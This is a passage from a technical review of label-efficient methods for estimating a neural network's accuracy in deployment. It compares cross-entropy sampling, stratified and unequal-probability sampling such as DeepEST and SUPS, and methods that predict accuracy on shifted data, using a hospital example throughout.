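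Li and colleagues tested this situation with networks that read handwritten digits. For three networks trained on correct labels, stratifying by confidence reduced the variance of the accuracy estimate to between 0.198 and 0.379 times that of random sampling. They trained three others on data in which the labels of two digits, such as 8 and 0, were swapped. These networks misread about a fifth of the test digits, and the same stratification increased the variance to between 2.9 and 3.8 times that of random sampling.

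Those figures are about what we would expect if confidence gave no information about accuracy. If accuracy were the same in every stratum, the 20/40/40 division of labels would have 3.25 times the variance of random sampling, because it takes so few labels from the largest stratum. Li and colleagues conclude that confidence strata are too fragile for testing a model in a new setting. Their experiment is stronger evidence against this division of labels than against the strata, since allocating labels in proportion to stratum size would have avoided almost all of the extra variance.

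### Cross-entropy sampling

Li and colleagues replaced confidence with a different Z, the outputs of the neurons in the network's last hidden layer, just before the layer that produces the probabilities. These outputs largely determine the answer, so they should be closely related to whether it is right. They also seem to remain useful when conditions change, since developers often adapt a network to a new task by retraining only the final layer. Li and colleagues give a third reason, that neurons in this layer are less correlated with each other than those in earlier layers.

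The method aims to choose 200 scans on which these neurons behave as they do across all the hospital's scans.

1. Run the network on all 10,000 scans and record the output of every neuron in the last hidden layer.
2. Divide each neuron's range of outputs into 20 equal sections, and calculate the share of scans that fall into each section.
3. Pick 30 scans at random to start the sample.
4. Draw 300 random groups of five scans each from the rest.
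5. For each group, calculate how well the sample would match the whole set if the group were added, and keep the group that gives the best match.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until the sample contains 200 scans, which takes 34 rounds. Then label the sample and report the share the model got right.

The measure of the match is cross-entropy. For one neuron it is

CE = −Σ P(z) log Q(z)

where P(z) is the share of all scans in section z and Q(z) is the share of the sample in that section. Suppose a neuron had only two sections, with 70% of all scans in the first and 30% in the second. Using natural logarithms, a sample split 50/50 would have a cross-entropy of 0.693, one split 90/10 would have 0.765, and one split 70/30 would have 0.611, the lowest possible value.

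Ideally, the sample would match the frequency of every combination of outputs. But even ten neurons with 20 sections each have about ten trillion combinations, far more than there are scans. Li and colleagues therefore treat the neurons as independent, calculating the cross-entropy of each one and minimising the average.

This shortcut can accept an unrepresentative sample. For example, two neurons might each be high on half of all scans, and be both high or both low on 90% of them. On the other 10%, only one is high, and each is the high one equally often. A sample made up only of these unusual scans, with equal numbers of both kinds, would match each neuron perfectly, because each would still be high on half the scans. The random start makes such an extreme sample unlikely, but the measure doesn't rule it out.

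The hospital could use this method if the provider gave it access to the network's neurons, and it would not need the training data. The computing costs little compared with the diagnoses. Choosing 100 inputs took about 8 seconds for a digit-recognition network and 7 minutes for a large ImageNet network.

Cross-entropy sampling is also closely related to coverage. If every combination of neuron outputs were equally common in use, minimising cross-entropy would spread the sample as evenly as possible over the combinations, much as coverage methods try to do. Unlike coverage methods, cross-entropy sampling accounts for how often each output occurs in use.

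### Li and colleagues' 20 experiments

Li and colleagues compared cross-entropy sampling with simple random sampling in 20 experiments. In the first 16, they drew samples of 35 to 180 inputs, 50 times at each size, and measured the mean squared error of the estimates against the accuracy on the full test set. A ratio of 0.5 in the table means cross-entropy sampling had half the mean squared error of random sampling, so it needed about half as many labels for the same precision.

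| Test | Experiments | Accuracy | Mean squared error relative to random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, correct training labels | 3 | 93.1% to 98.7% | 0.588 to 0.708 |
| Digits, swapped training labels | 3 | 77.3% to 79.5% | 0.380 to 0.499 |
| Steering a car, original images | 2 | 90.4% to 91.8% | 0.588 to 0.592 |
| Steering a car, blocked camera or changed light | 4 | 83.5% to 89.8% | 0.375 to 0.526 |
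| ImageNet, original images | 2 | 72.7% to 75.9% | 0.471 to 0.567 |
| ImageNet, low resolution | 2 | 63.3% to 68.8% | 0.436 to 0.470 |
| Only 100 or 300 unlabelled inputs available | 4 | 78.4% to 88.3% | 0.375 to 0.594 |

Accuracy for the steering networks is again one minus the mean squared error. The networks give no confidence scores, so stratifying by confidence was not possible.

Cross-entropy sampling beat random sampling in every experiment and did best where conditions differed from training, which is where the hospital would want it to work. It helped least with the most accurate digit network, where it reduced the number of labels needed by about 30%. Confidence strata worked much better for that network, and Li and colleagues suggest switching to them when accuracy is very high. A tester needs a rough idea of the accuracy before following this advice, and high accuracy on the provider's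 data would not be enough to justify switching.

The four experiments with few unlabelled inputs may overstate the method's advantage over random sampling. In these experiments, Li and colleagues selected 30 of 100 inputs or 50 of 300. Their formula for random sampling allows repeats. If their experiments did too, avoiding repeats would by itself have reduced the variance by about 30% in the first case and 16% in the second.

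### Is the estimate unbiased?

Li and colleagues report the plain share of correct answers in the selected sample and say this estimate is unbiased. They argue that overall accuracy equals the accuracy for each value of Z, averaged over how often each value occurs, so a sample with the right mix of values should have the right accuracy on average. The argument holds only if the sample reproduces the mix exactly and the inputs with each value are chosen at random. A sample of 200 scans can't reproduce trillions of combinations, and the search makes some scans more likely to be selected than others.

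A tiny example shows how bias can arise. Suppose there are three scans and one neuron, whose output is low for two scans and high for the third. The tester can label two scans and picks the pair with the lowest cross-entropy. A pair with two low outputs leaves the high section empty, which makes the cross-entropy infinite, so the tester always picks a pair that includes the scan with the high output. If the model misreads only that scan, its true accuracy is two thirds but the estimate is always one half.

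The 2021 experiments by Guerriero and colleagues provide evidence of bias in practice. One of their networks misclassified 1,934 of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, so an unbiased sample of 200 should contain 38.7 failures on average. Over 30 repetitions, cross-entropy sampling selected an average of only 33.8, with a standard deviation of 3.9. This shortfall is about seven times the standard error of the average, too large to be due to chance, and it made the network look about 2.5 percentage points more accurate than it was. Random sampling selected 37.9 failures on average, close to the expected 38.7.

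On the same network, the estimates from cross-entropy sampling had only about 37% of the variance of those from random sampling. But because of their bias, their mean squared error was almost the same. Guerriero and colleagues also found that on their least accurate network, the estimates from cross-entropy sampling moved away from the true accuracy as the sample grew from 200 to 800 labels. Li and colleagues, by contrast, reported a stable advantage over random sampling up to 2,500 labels in an additional experiment.

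Bias does not invalidate the 20 experiments, because they measured the distance from the true accuracy, which includes any bias. It is more of a problem for a tester who has one sample and cannot know the true accuracy. The usual confidence interval assumes random selection, so the tester can't use it to detect that the search has systematically avoided failures.

### Correcting for unequal chances of selection

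A tester who favours likely failures can correct for it with the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, published in 1952, which divides each observation by the input's chance of selection. If yᵢ is 1 when the model fails on input i and 0 otherwise, and πᵢ is the probability that the sample includes the input, the estimated failure rate is

(1/N) × Σ yᵢ/πᵢ, summed over the labelled inputs

Suppose there are three scans and the tester can label only one. The tester is 60% likely to select the first, because the model is least confident about it, and 30% and 10% likely to select the others. If the model misreads only the first scan, the true failure rate is one third. The estimate is (1/3)/0.6 = 0.556 when the tester selects that scan and zero otherwise. Over many repetitions, the estimates average 0.6 × 0.556 = 0.333, which matches the true rate.

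Suppose the model misreads only the third scan, the one it is most confident about. The estimated failure rate is (1/3)/0.1 = 3.33, or 333%, if the tester draws this scan, and 0% otherwise. The average is still one third, but no single estimate is close to it. Unequal chances therefore improve the estimate when the scans considered likely to fail do fail more often, but can make it much worse when the model is confidently wrong.

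The weighted average for strata is a special case of this estimator. With the 40/80/80 division, a scan in the top stratum has a 40 in 8,000 chance of selection, so each failure found there stands for 200 scans. A failure in either of the other strata stands for 12.5.

One remedy for extreme results is the Hájek estimator, which divides the sum of yᵢ/πᵢ by the sum of 1/πᵢ instead of by N. The estimated failure rate can then never exceed 100%. According to Asgari and colleagues, this adds a little bias but greatly reduces variance when the chances of selection are very unequal.

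### Estimating accuracy while looking for failures

Guerriero and colleagues argued that a representative sample contains few failures if the model is good, so most of the labels don't help improve the model. Their method, DeepEST, gives inputs unequal chances of being selected and tries to find many failures and estimate accuracy from the same labels.

DeepEST gives each input a score for how likely the model is to fail on it. The score can come from the model's confidence, either of the two surprise measures, or a combination of confidence and distance-based surprise. DeepEST chooses the first input at random, then draws each later one from the high-scoring inputs with probability 0.8 and from all remaining inputs with probability 0.2. In the version that uses confidence, an input counts as high-scoring if the model's confidence is below 0.7.

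With the weights as Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2024), in *DeepSample*, later restated them, the chance of selecting input i at a given step simplifies to

qᵢ = 0.8 × sᵢ/Σs + 0.2/M

Here sᵢ is the input's score if it is above the threshold and zero otherwise, Σs is the sum of these scores over the unlabelled inputs, and M is the number of unlabelled inputs. The weights depend only on the scores and not on the labels obtained so far, so finding a failure does not make the method search for similar ones. Guerriero and colleagues nevertheless call the method adaptive and hope it will find clusters of failures.

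After labelling each input, DeepEST estimates the total number of failures. It adds the number of failures it had already found to the new input's yᵢ/qᵢ, which estimates how many failures remained among the unlabelled inputs. It then divides this total by N to get a failure rate. The final estimate is the average of the rates from all the steps.

Suppose the tester has labelled 100 of the hospital's 10,000 scans and found 40 failures. Another 800 scans are above the threshold, all with the same score. The chance of selecting any one of these next is 0.8/800 + 0.2/9,900 = 0.00102. If the tester draws one and the model has misread it, the estimate for this step is 40 + 1/0.00102 = 1,020 failures, or 10.2%. If the model has read it correctly, the estimate is 40 failures, or 0.4%. Neither estimate is reliable alone, but each step's estimate is correct on average.

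DeepEST's random draws can select any scan, so it can also find mistakes the model made with high confidence. But a scan the model is confident about has only a 0.2/9,900 chance of being selected at a given step, or about one in 49,500. If the model has misread that scan, the estimate for the step is about 49,500 failures in a set of 10,000 scans. Averaged over 200 steps, this one label raises the estimated failure rate by about 2.5 percentage points, compared with 0.5 for a failure in a simple random sample. In *DeepSample*, Guerriero and colleagues saw such spikes in another method with unequal selection chances whenever it selected a failure on which the model was highly confident.

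Missing these failures instead tends to make the estimate too high. If 300 of the hospital's scans were confident mistakes, as in the earlier example of an unfamiliar tumour, about 40 of DeepEST's 200 draws would have a chance of finding one. There is a 30% chance that none of them would, and the estimated accuracy would then tend to be about three points too high.

In the 2021 experiments, Guerriero and colleagues tested five combinations of network and data, using 200 labels for each and repeating every test 30 times. In the table, "random" means simple random sampling, and the last two columns list the methods in the order given in their headings.

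| Network and data | Accuracy | Failures found: random / cross-entropy / DeepEST with confidence / DeepEST combined | Mean squared error relative to random: cross-entropy / DeepEST with confidence / DeepEST combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| CN5, digits | 99.05% | 1.9 / 2.2 / 44.6 / 11.9 | 1.12 / 1.23 / 0.13 |
| LeNet-5, digits | 98.68% | 2.8 / 2.0 / 65.1 / 24.1 | 0.40 / 1.58 / 0.06 |
| CN12, CIFAR-10 | 80.66% | 37.9 / 33.8 / 106.1 / 70.8 | 0.95 / 1.58 / 0.36 |
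| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 93.59% | 12.6 / 13.0 / 85.0 / 24.9 | 1.10 / 7.24 / 1.97 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-100 | 70.48% | 57.3 / 55.8 / 131.2 / 108.7 | 1.20 / 3.34 / 1.45 |

When DeepEST used confidence, it found between 2.3 and 23.5 times as many failures as random sampling. On the first digit network, its 200 labelled inputs included almost half of the 95 failures. But its accuracy estimates were less precise than random sampling's in all five tests, and much less precise for the two VGG16 networks. Confident mistakes probably caused this. Guerriero and colleagues found that the CIFAR-100 network was often wrong even when its confidence was high.

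The combined score found fewer failures but gave better estimates. Its mean squared error was far below random sampling's in three tests and above it in the other two. With only 30 repetitions, the measured errors of two equally good methods could easily differ by a factor of up to two. The combined score's results on the VGG16 networks, and most of the results for cross-entropy sampling, are therefore consistent with no real difference from random sampling. Sample size also mattered, as random sampling was better than the combined score on the CIFAR-100 network with 50 or 100 labels.

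DeepEST also gave close estimates in a small trial with shifted data. In *Iterative Assessment and Improvement of DNN Operational Accuracy*, Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2023) swapped the labels of the digits 2 and 7 in the data a network received in use. Over the next three rounds of testing and retraining, the network's true accuracy was 70.0%, 72.6% and 78.1%, and DeepEST's average estimates were 71.3%, 71.9% and 78.4%. But the researchers labelled 500 of the 1,000 inputs in each round, and a random sample of that size would have been about as accurate.

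The provider could try the combined score when it wants both an accuracy estimate and failures to learn from. The hospital could not, because the combined score includes distance-based surprise, which requires training data the hospital doesn't have. It could instead use DeepEST with the model's confidence as the score, but if it only needs an accuracy estimate, proportional sampling from confidence strata is safer.

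## How the selection methods compare in experiments

Most results so far come from researchers testing their own method against a few others. Three larger comparisons each ran at least eight methods on the same data. The first was *DeepSample*, which Guerriero and colleagues published in 2024. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues compared methods designed for three different goals, and Asgari and colleagues checked whether results from image classifiers also hold for language models that classify program code.

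| | Guerriero and colleagues, 2024 | Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | Asgari and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | 8 | 15 | 13 |
| Models and data | 9 image classifiers and 2 steering networks | 30 combinations of model and data: digits, steering, Android apps, film reviews | 17 code classifiers: copied code, security flaws, maintenance problems |
| Labels | 50 to 800, mainly 200 | 50, 100, 150 and 200 | 50 to 800, mainly 200 |
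| Repetitions | 30 | 3 for methods that involve chance | 30 |
| Accuracy estimate | Each method's own formula | Share correct among the selected inputs | Each method's own formula |

In 17 of their 30 combinations, Zhang and colleagues changed the data to create a distribution shift. For example, they mixed ordinary digits with attacked ones, or made 80% of the film reviews positive.

### Estimating accuracy

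In *DeepSample*, most methods estimated accuracy about as well as simple random sampling, but DeepEST and two-stage sampling were clearly worse. Two-stage sampling favours groups of inputs that look risky, then picks at random within the group. Its estimates were occasionally far off because the model had made mistakes with high confidence.

Guerriero and colleagues also counted how often each method ranked among the three most accurate across 24 comparisons. Stratified sampling did so 22 times and random sampling 12 times. These counts don't show how large the differences were, and Guerriero and colleagues warn that the top three may be practically equal.

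Asgari and colleagues found a small but consistent advantage for two kinds of stratified sampling, KCenterHT and D2Strat. Both divide the inputs by a risk score, such as one minus the model's confidence. KCenterHT picks centres one at a time, each time choosing the input whose score is farthest from those already picked. Every other input then joins the centre with the closest score. If the hospital's confidence scores ran from 0.50 to 1.00 and the first centre was at 1.00, the next would be at 0.50 and the one after that near 0.75. The strata would then be the scans below about 0.625, those between 0.625 and 0.875, and those above 0.875. D2Strat picks its centres at random, but is more likely to pick inputs whose scores are far from the existing centres. Both methods then proceed like ordinary stratified sampling.

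The table gives the root mean squared error, an estimate's typical distance from the true accuracy, in percentage points. The ranges cover seven risk scores. The last column gives the number of failures found among 200 labelled inputs when confidence was the risk score.

| Method | Error: copied code | Error: maintenance problems | Error: security flaws | Failures found, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
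| Random | 2.5 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 41 / 80 / 77 |
| KCenterHT | 1.9 to 2.3 | 2.1 to 3.0 | 2.8 to 3.3 | 42 / 80 / 76 |
| D2Strat | 2.0 to 2.4 | 2.2 to 3.2 | 3.1 to 3.4 | 42 / 80 / 77 |
| SUPS | 2.2 to 2.7 | 3.0 to 3.5 | 3.1 to 3.9 | 44 / 89 / 83 |
| DeepEST | 4.9 to 5.9 | 4.9 to 8.8 | 8.4 to 9.6 | 76 / 102 / 95 |
| RHC | 8.5 to 11.3 | 6.1 to 13.2 | 12.5 to 16.7 | 83 / 102 / 92 |

KCenterHT beat random sampling on all three tasks with all seven scores, so its advantage doesn't depend on choosing a particular score. For copied code, it reduced the error from roughly 2.5 points to 2.0, and random sampling would need about 310 labels to match what KCenterHT achieved with 200. For security flaws, the error fell from 3.4 to about 3.1, and random sampling would need about 240.

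Stratified sampling can also be less accurate than random sampling. The version that did best in *DeepSample* gives more labels to strata in which the risk score varies more. With confidence as the score, it did worse than random sampling on all three of Asgari and colleagues' tasks, with errors of 4.1 to 4.7 points. Confidence can vary a lot within a stratum even when the model's correctness doesn't, so this rule can give extra labels to strata that don't need them.

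### DeepEST without its correction

Zhang and colleagues reported much larger errors. For classifiers, accuracy estimates were off by an average of 1.97 points with random selection, 22.68 with DeepEST, 35.87 with DeepGini and 73.07 with distance-based surprise. In theory, random samples of these sizes should give an error of a little over two points, which is close to the reported result.

DeepEST's result is misleading because Zhang and colleagues estimated accuracy for every method as the plain share of correct answers among the selected inputs, without DeepEST's correction for favouring likely failures. The published counts confirm this. For one digit network, DeepEST selected 125 inputs on average, of which 34.75 (27.8%) were failures. The network's true failure rate was 1.32%, so the uncorrected accuracy estimate should be about 26.5 points too low, which is close to the reported error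 of 26.35.

More labels would not have made up for the missing correction. When Zhang and colleagues labelled 500 to 1,000 film reviews, DeepEST's error was still 22.28 points, compared with 1.29 for random selection.

Even with the correction, DeepEST isn't a good choice for estimating accuracy. When Asgari and colleagues applied it, DeepEST's errors were still 1.4 to 2.8 times those of random sampling. *DeepSample* also used corrected estimates and reached a similar conclusion, which is more convincing because it came from DeepEST's inventors.

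DeepGini and distance-based surprise have no such correction, so their results show how much a ranked sample's accuracy can differ from the model's true accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that testers should choose diverse inputs to estimate accuracy, but their results are better evidence for random selection. They base the conclusion on random selection and two methods that pick inputs as different from one another as possible. Those two methods had errors of 2.16 and 2.19 points. Random selection, which does not select for diversity, had a lower error than either.

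### What happened to cross-entropy sampling

In 2019, Li and colleagues found that cross-entropy sampling needed about half as many labels as random sampling, but in Zhang and colleagues' experiments it was less accurate than random selection. Its average error was about 3.3 points for classifiers and 10.03 points for steering networks, compared with 1.97 and 1.6 for random selection. The missing correction can't explain this result, because cross-entropy sampling uses the plain share of correct answers anyway.

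Attacked inputs account for part of the difference. When half the digits were attacked, cross-entropy sampling was off by 22.19 points and random selection by 3.96. For attacked road images, the errors were 40.44 and 4.04. Li and colleagues had tested blocked cameras and poor lighting, but not attacks like these. One possible cause is that the method heavily penalizes leaving any section of a neuron's range empty. If attacked images push neurons to unusual values, the search will select too many of them to fill those sections. Without these two data sets, the average errors fall to about 2.4 points for classifiers and 5.7 for steering networks, still higher than random selection's 1.9 and 1.3.

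Bias is another cause, and the failure counts in *DeepSample* show how it can grow. Guerriero and colleagues trained three networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The networks misclassified 39.2% of the images on average, and an unbiased sample should contain the same share of failures.

| Labels | Failures expected | Found by random sampling | Found by cross-entropy sampling | Resulting overestimate of accuracy |
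|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 19.6 | 20.8 | 19.7 | None |
| 200 | 78.3 | 78.0 | 70.4 | 4.0 points |
| 800 | 313.3 | 315.0 | 270.5 | 5.4 points |

If the *DeepSample* experiments began with 30 random inputs, as Li and colleagues' did, the search chose 20 of the inputs in a 50-label sample and 770 of those in an 800-label sample, which would explain why the bias grew. Random sampling with 800 labels has a typical error of 1.7 points here, so a bias of 5.4 points outweighs any reduction in variance. For one of the three networks, the estimates were less accurate with 800 labels than with 50.

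The bias depends on the data. With 800 labels, the same calculation overestimates by about one point on CIFAR-10 and underestimates by half a point on digits. The method also did well on the two steering networks in *DeepSample*, which had the same designs as Li and colleagues' networks. It ranked first there by root mean squared error, although the paper's text says it never reached the top three.

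Zhang and colleagues used other steering networks. On unaltered road images from the same collection, cross-entropy sampling had errors of 1.1 to 12.4 points, while the errors of random selection never exceeded 1.7. Zhang and colleagues drew only 12 samples for each combination of network and data, compared with Li and colleagues' 1,500 in most experiments, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a gap of 11 points is hard to attribute to chance. The 2019 result was probably correct for the networks Li and colleagues tested. A tester with a new network and a single sample can't tell whether it will hold for that network, which is a good reason to prefer a method whose estimates are unbiased for any network.

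### Finding failures

Methods that favour risky inputs find many more failures than random sampling. When Guerriero and colleagues used confidence as the risk score, they found the following numbers of failures with 200 labels.

| Data | Random | Cross-entropy | Stratified | SUPS | RHC | DeepEST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 14.6 | 15.6 | 38.4 | 69.8 | 70.6 | 80.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 57.3 | 55.8 | 78.7 | 106.9 | 106.0 | 108.7 |
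| CIFAR-100 | 78.0 | 70.4 | 109.2 | 143.6 | 142.3 | 136.4 |

SUPS, or simple unequal probability sampling, selects each input with a probability proportional to its risk score. If the score is one minus confidence, a scan with confidence 0.55 is 45 times as likely to be selected as one with confidence 0.99. Guerriero and colleagues recommend SUPS and RHC for testers who want to find failures and estimate accuracy, because the two methods found nearly as many failures as DeepEST and gave better estimates.

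This compromise worked less well for code. In Asgari and colleagues' experiments, SUPS estimated accuracy about as well as random sampling but found only about 4 to 9 more failures per 200 labels. DeepEST found 18 to 36 more than random sampling, but its accuracy estimates were much worse.

The two studies' results differ even more for RHC, named after the statisticians Rao, Hartley and Cochran. RHC divides the inputs at random into as many groups as there are labels, then draws one input from each group with probability proportional to its score. With groups of equal size, its estimates can't have higher variance than those of SUPS, and in a large dataset it should find almost the same number of failures as SUPS. The results in *DeepSample* fit this. But on Asgari and colleagues' 415,416 pairs of code fragments, RHC found 83 failures to SUPS's 44, and its errors were roughly four times as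 large. Asgari and colleagues don't mention the groups when they describe the method, so they probably tested a different procedure under the same name, and their results are weak evidence against the method in *DeepSample*.

Distance-based surprise did unexpectedly well in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, finding an average of 105 failures among 125 labelled inputs, compared with 59 for DeepGini and about 16 for random selection. Weiss and Tonella had found that DeepGini did better than distance-based surprise. In *DeepSample*, confidence revealed the most failures in 243 of 270 comparisons and distance-based surprise in only 19.

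The choice of data explains some of this. Zhang and colleagues often mixed in inputs from a different source, which favors surprise because it measures how unfamiliar an input is. On ordinary digits, the results varied by network. For the least accurate network, DeepGini found 69 failures and distance-based surprise found 45.

The results for ordinary film reviews are harder to explain. The four networks classified 85% to 88% of reviews correctly, yet they misclassified 116 to 124 of the 125 reviews that distance-based surprise selected. Each review is either positive or negative, so a developer could correct nearly all of these mistakes without any labels by reversing the network's answer. It would be remarkable if a score calculated from a network's own neurons could identify its mistakes so reliably. Someone should reproduce this result before testers spend extra computing time on the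 method.

For steering networks, which give no confidence scores, selecting images to increase neuron coverage found more inaccurate predictions than any other method, about 66 of 125 compared with 38 for random selection. Earlier experiments with generated images suggested it would do worse. The selected images gave very poor accuracy estimates, with an average error of 20 points.

### Failures and faults

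Many failures may have the same cause, so a tester who counts failures can overestimate how much they have learned. Zhang and colleagues call such a cause a fault, and they estimated the number of faults by grouping similar failures.

1. A pretrained network converts each misclassified input into a list of numbers that describes its features.
2. A program called UMAP shortens the list while trying to keep similar inputs close together.
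3. An algorithm called DBSCAN finds regions where many inputs lie close together, and treats each region as a cluster.

Zhang and colleagues counted each cluster as one fault. To check this, they picked three clusters at random for each type of data and retrained a network on 85% of the failures in one cluster. If the cluster's failures share a single cause, retraining should also fix the remaining 15%, but not the failures in other clusters.

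| Data | Average gain on the rest of the cluster | Average gain on other clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 67 points | 21 points |
| Steering | 87 points | 19 points |
| Android apps | 81 points | 32 points |
| Film reviews | 79 points | 16 points |

The differences are large enough to make the clusters useful for planning repairs, but they are weaker evidence that each cluster corresponds to exactly one fault. Clustering groups similar failures, and training on some examples usually helps with similar ones, whatever caused the mistakes. The gains on other clusters also suggest that some clusters share causes.

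Some of the published cluster counts can't be right. For one set of Android apps, the published averages for random selection are 0.25 failures and 4.25 clusters, but every cluster must contain at least one failure.

Even so, the counts show why failures and faults need separate measures. For one film-review network, distance-based surprise found about 119 failures in 2.5 clusters on average. A method called DAT, which combines uncertain inputs from familiar data with random ones from unfamiliar data, found 31 failures in 7.5 clusters. A developer who wants to find different problems to fix might learn more from DAT's 31 failures.

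Finding the most failures didn't lead to the best repairs either. After retraining on the selected inputs, accuracy on the remaining ones rose by an average of 4.04 points with random selection and 4.46 with the best method, likelihood-based surprise. With distance-based surprise, it fell by 0.28 points. The worst results were for Android apps from 2018 and 2019, where accuracy dropped by 23 and 28 points. Zhang and colleagues retrained the app classifiers only on the selected inputs, nearly all of which were failures. This may have made the classifiers worse at the kinds of inputs they had previously classified correctly.

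### Choosing a method

These comparisons give the hospital no reason to stop using proportional sampling from confidence strata to estimate accuracy. For testers with other goals, other methods are better starting points. The scores take little time to compute. In Asgari and colleagues' experiments, running the models and calculating all seven scores typically took less than four minutes per 1,000 inputs.

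| Goal | Method to try first | Can the same labels estimate accuracy? |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate accuracy without relying on any score | Simple random sampling | Yes, from the plain share correct |
| Estimate accuracy with fewer labels | Random sampling within strata based on a risk score | Yes, weighted by stratum size |
| Find as many failures as possible | Lowest confidence or highest DeepGini first | No |
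| Find different kinds of fault | Uncertain inputs plus random unfamiliar ones, with the failures then clustered | No |
| Find failures and estimate accuracy | SUPS, or DeepEST if failures matter more | Yes, but only with the method's correction |
| Retrain the model | Random selection, as a baseline for any other method | Yes, for the model before retraining |

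## Predicting accuracy on new data with few or no new labels

A random sample measures a model's accuracy for the period it came from. If the hospital then buys another scanner or starts receiving scans from a second clinic, it has to pay for a new sample. Several methods instead predict the model's current accuracy by combining the hospital's labelled past scans with its thousands of unlabelled new ones.

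### Reusing an old test set

Taskazan and colleagues start with a labelled test set that may be out of date and a batch of unlabelled inputs from current use. Their method measures how often the model was right in the past at each level of confidence, then applies those rates to the new inputs.

1. Run the model on the old test inputs and sort them into equally wide bins by confidence score.
2. Record the share of inputs the model got right in each bin.
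3. Run the model on the new inputs and give each one the accuracy of its bin.
4. Average these accuracies over all the new inputs.

Suppose the hospital has used a model for a year and has 1,000 labelled scans from that time and 10,000 new scans. Three bins are enough to show the calculation.

| Confidence | Accuracy on old scans | Share of old scans | Share of new scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.95 | 80% | 50% |
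| Middle | 0.70 | 10% | 30% |
| Low | 0.50 | 10% | 20% |

On the old scans, the model's accuracy was 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.88. Its predicted accuracy on the new scans is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.785. This is the same weighted average as in stratified sampling, except that the accuracies come from the old scans.

A hospital with no labelled scans could ask the provider for the accuracy in each bin, which the provider could supply without sharing its proprietary data.

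A model is calibrated if its confidence scores match its accuracy, so that it is right on 90% of the inputs it scores 0.90. Neural networks are often overconfident. Step 2 corrects this by replacing each score with a measured accuracy, but a correction based on last year's scans may be wrong for this year's. Suppose the new scanner causes confident mistakes that lower accuracy in the top bin to 0.85. The true accuracy is then 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.735, or 73.5%. The scans and confidence scores are the same as before, so the hospital would still predict 78.5%, however many unlabelled scans it collected.

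### Matching the old test set to the new inputs

Taskazan and colleagues also change the test set itself, so that it resembles the new inputs. They first describe each input by its features and the model's probabilities. An algorithm called K-means then sorts the old and new inputs together into K clusters of similar ones. Each test input gets a weight that depends on its cluster:

weight = (share of new inputs in the cluster) / (share of test inputs in the cluster)

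If a cluster holds 40% of the test inputs but only 20% of the new ones, its weight is 0.5. If another holds 5% of the test inputs and 20% of the new ones, its weight is 4. The method drops inputs with very low weights and copies the others in proportion to their weights, so an input from the second cluster appears eight times as often as one from the first. The tester can measure accuracy directly on this resampled test set or use it to fill the confidence bins.

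Reweighting is correct under covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes but the probability of each answer for a given input does not. The change in the mix of scanner makes was a shift of this kind, because the model was right on 96% of scans from one make and 80% from the other, both in the provider's test set and at the hospital. Reweighting the test set by make would have given 0.3 × 0.96 + 0.7 × 0.80 = 84.8%, the model's true accuracy at the hospital. But if the hospital had used a third make that was missing from the test set, reweighting could not have accounted for it.

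When the tester can get some new labels, Taskazan and colleagues add them in small batches and delete an equal number of old ones. They tried choosing the labels to add and delete at random, and they tried adding first to the bins where results vary most and deleting first from those where they vary least. The standard deviation is 0.50 in a bin with 50% accuracy and 0.22 in one with 95%. The second method would send the hospital's new labels to the low-confidence bin first, although the unnoticed drop in accuracy was in the top-confidence bin.

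### The 128 experiments

Taskazan and colleagues used three small datasets: a bank's marketing calls, credit card defaults and pictures of clothing. They divided each dataset into two groups by a feature, such as whether the bank had called a mobile phone, and divided the marketing data in two different ways. They then mixed the groups in one proportion for the training and test sets and in the reverse proportion for the production set. Four divisions, eight proportions and four ways of updating the test set gave 128 experiments, with test sets of 553 to 1,403 inputs.

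Each experiment's score is the area under a curve that plots the error in the accuracy estimate against the number of new labels, so a smaller score is better. In the table, moderate shifts reverse a mix of 30–70 or 40–60, and extreme shifts reverse a mix of 10–90 or 20–80.

| Method | All shifts | Moderate shifts | Extreme shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence bins and resampling | 86.7 | 50.1 | 123.3 |
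| Confidence bins alone | 104.0 | 48.5 | 159.4 |
| Resampling alone | 106.2 | 62.3 | 150.1 |
| Ordinary test set | 192.2 | 101.1 | 283.2 |

The overall difference between the first two methods was not statistically significant, but resampling clearly helped when the shift was extreme. Deleting old labels also helped, reducing the average area from about 134 to 111. Prioritizing uncertain bins made almost no difference.

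Taskazan and colleagues conclude that their methods need 80–100% fewer labels than an ordinary test set to estimate accuracy to within five percentage points, although their detailed results give these savings for a tolerance of six. The savings would be smaller in practice, because the ordinary test set in the comparison still contained outdated inputs that biased its estimate. A tester could instead discard the old inputs and label a few new ones at random. About 64 random labels give an average error of five points or less, whatever the model's accuracy. On the marketing data, the reported saving was 150 to 650 labels, which is more than such a sample would need in total.

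The experiments also favoured the methods because covariate shift was close to guaranteed, whereas the hospital would have to assume it. Both groups came from the same dataset, and mixing them in different proportions does not change what the features mean.

### Thresholded confidence

The simplest prediction that needs no new labels is the model's average confidence on the new inputs. It is usually too high, because networks are overconfident. A common correction is temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw score for each answer by a constant T before the network converts the scores into probabilities. If "benign" scores 4 more than "malignant", its probability is 0.98. Setting T = 2 reduces the difference to 2 and the probability to 0.88. The tester picks the T that makes confidence match accuracy on old labelled data.

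Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed average thresholded confidence, which counts inputs above a threshold instead of averaging scores. The tester sets the threshold t on old labelled inputs so that

share of old inputs with confidence above t = accuracy on old inputs

The predicted accuracy is then the share of new inputs with confidence above the threshold t. If the model was right on 880 of 1,000 old scans, t lies just below the 880th highest confidence score. If 7,600 of 10,000 new scans score above t, the predicted accuracy is 76%. The 880 old scans above t need not be the ones the model got right, because only the totals have to match.

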